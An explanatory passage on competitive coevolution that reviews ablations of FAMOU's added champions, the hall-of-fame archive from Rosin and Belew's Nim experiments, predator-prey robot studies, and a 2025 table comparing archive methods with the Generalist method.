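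The added champions may not be the main reason for FAMOU's better results, because the systems differ in many other ways and FAMOU used more computation for the same number of steps. When Li and colleagues switched off only the added champions, a score combining wins and winning margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450. That was a single run, and the scores from three runs of the full system with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.108. Switching off the longer replays lowered the score more, to 0.385, but switching off all three features gave 0.432. Differences between single runs are evidently too noisy to rank the features.

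The replays also matter for an archive. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. A search that chose champions on three games would fill its archive largely with lucky programs, and every later candidate would have to play against them.

### The hall of fame

The practice of saving old champions as opponents goes back to *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), where Rosin and Belew called it the hall of fame. Two populations evolve against each other, and new candidates also face good individuals from earlier generations of the opposing population. An ability that no current opponent tests therefore still affects the score. They tried this on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, along with two other techniques. One works like the resource sharing used on the majority task, and the other selects a strong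 and varied sample of opponents.

In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and usually whoever takes the last object wins. The perfect strategy is known, so researchers can check an evolved player exactly. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, a theoretical study of such games, notes that Rosin and Belew used four piles and found the problem difficult. A blog post, *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005), quotes a passage, apparently from an earlier version of their work, that helps explain why. Players that make a wrong first move but otherwise play well are hard to beat, so the search spends a long time on them. With well-tuned settings, the search found perfect play after about 150 million games. This shows that co-evolution could solve the game, but not how much the saved opponents contributed.

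Later work with robots found a limit to the idea. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved robot predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. The hall of fame made newer robots significantly better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, but in some comparisons those robots lost to robots evolved without it. An archive contains only strategies that one search has already found, so a candidate can master all of them and remain weak against others. Exposing this weakness requires tests against outside opponents, like the 317 human-written Core War programs.

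Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods on a similar task, running each method ten times with 75 billion simulation steps per run. A predator scores higher the sooner it catches its prey. The last column gives the average score of each method's best predators against the best prey from all four methods.

| Method | Opponents | Evolving parents per side | Predator score |
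|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random sample of past champions | 1 | 0.282 |
| Maxsolve* | The same, but dropping dominated champions once the archive is full | 1 | 0.335 |
| Archive* | Random sample from an archive shared by ten populations | 10 | 0.415 |
| Generalist | Current opponents only, no archive | 80 | 0.572 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, but the three with archives also had setbacks. The Generalist method significantly outperformed the others for both predators and prey. It evolves copies of ten robots against ten opponents for 20 generations, then tests the evolved copies against all 80 current opponents. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better against the full set. Most of the 80 opponents played no part in evolving that copy, so the test works like a validation check inside the search and discards changes that help only against the ten.

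Variety among the opponents, past or present, may explain much of the difference, with the check explaining only part of it. The methods with more evolving parents also scored higher, and ten populations sharing an archive did significantly better than one population with its own archive. Running the Generalist method without its check, or the archive method with 80 populations, would separate the two effects.
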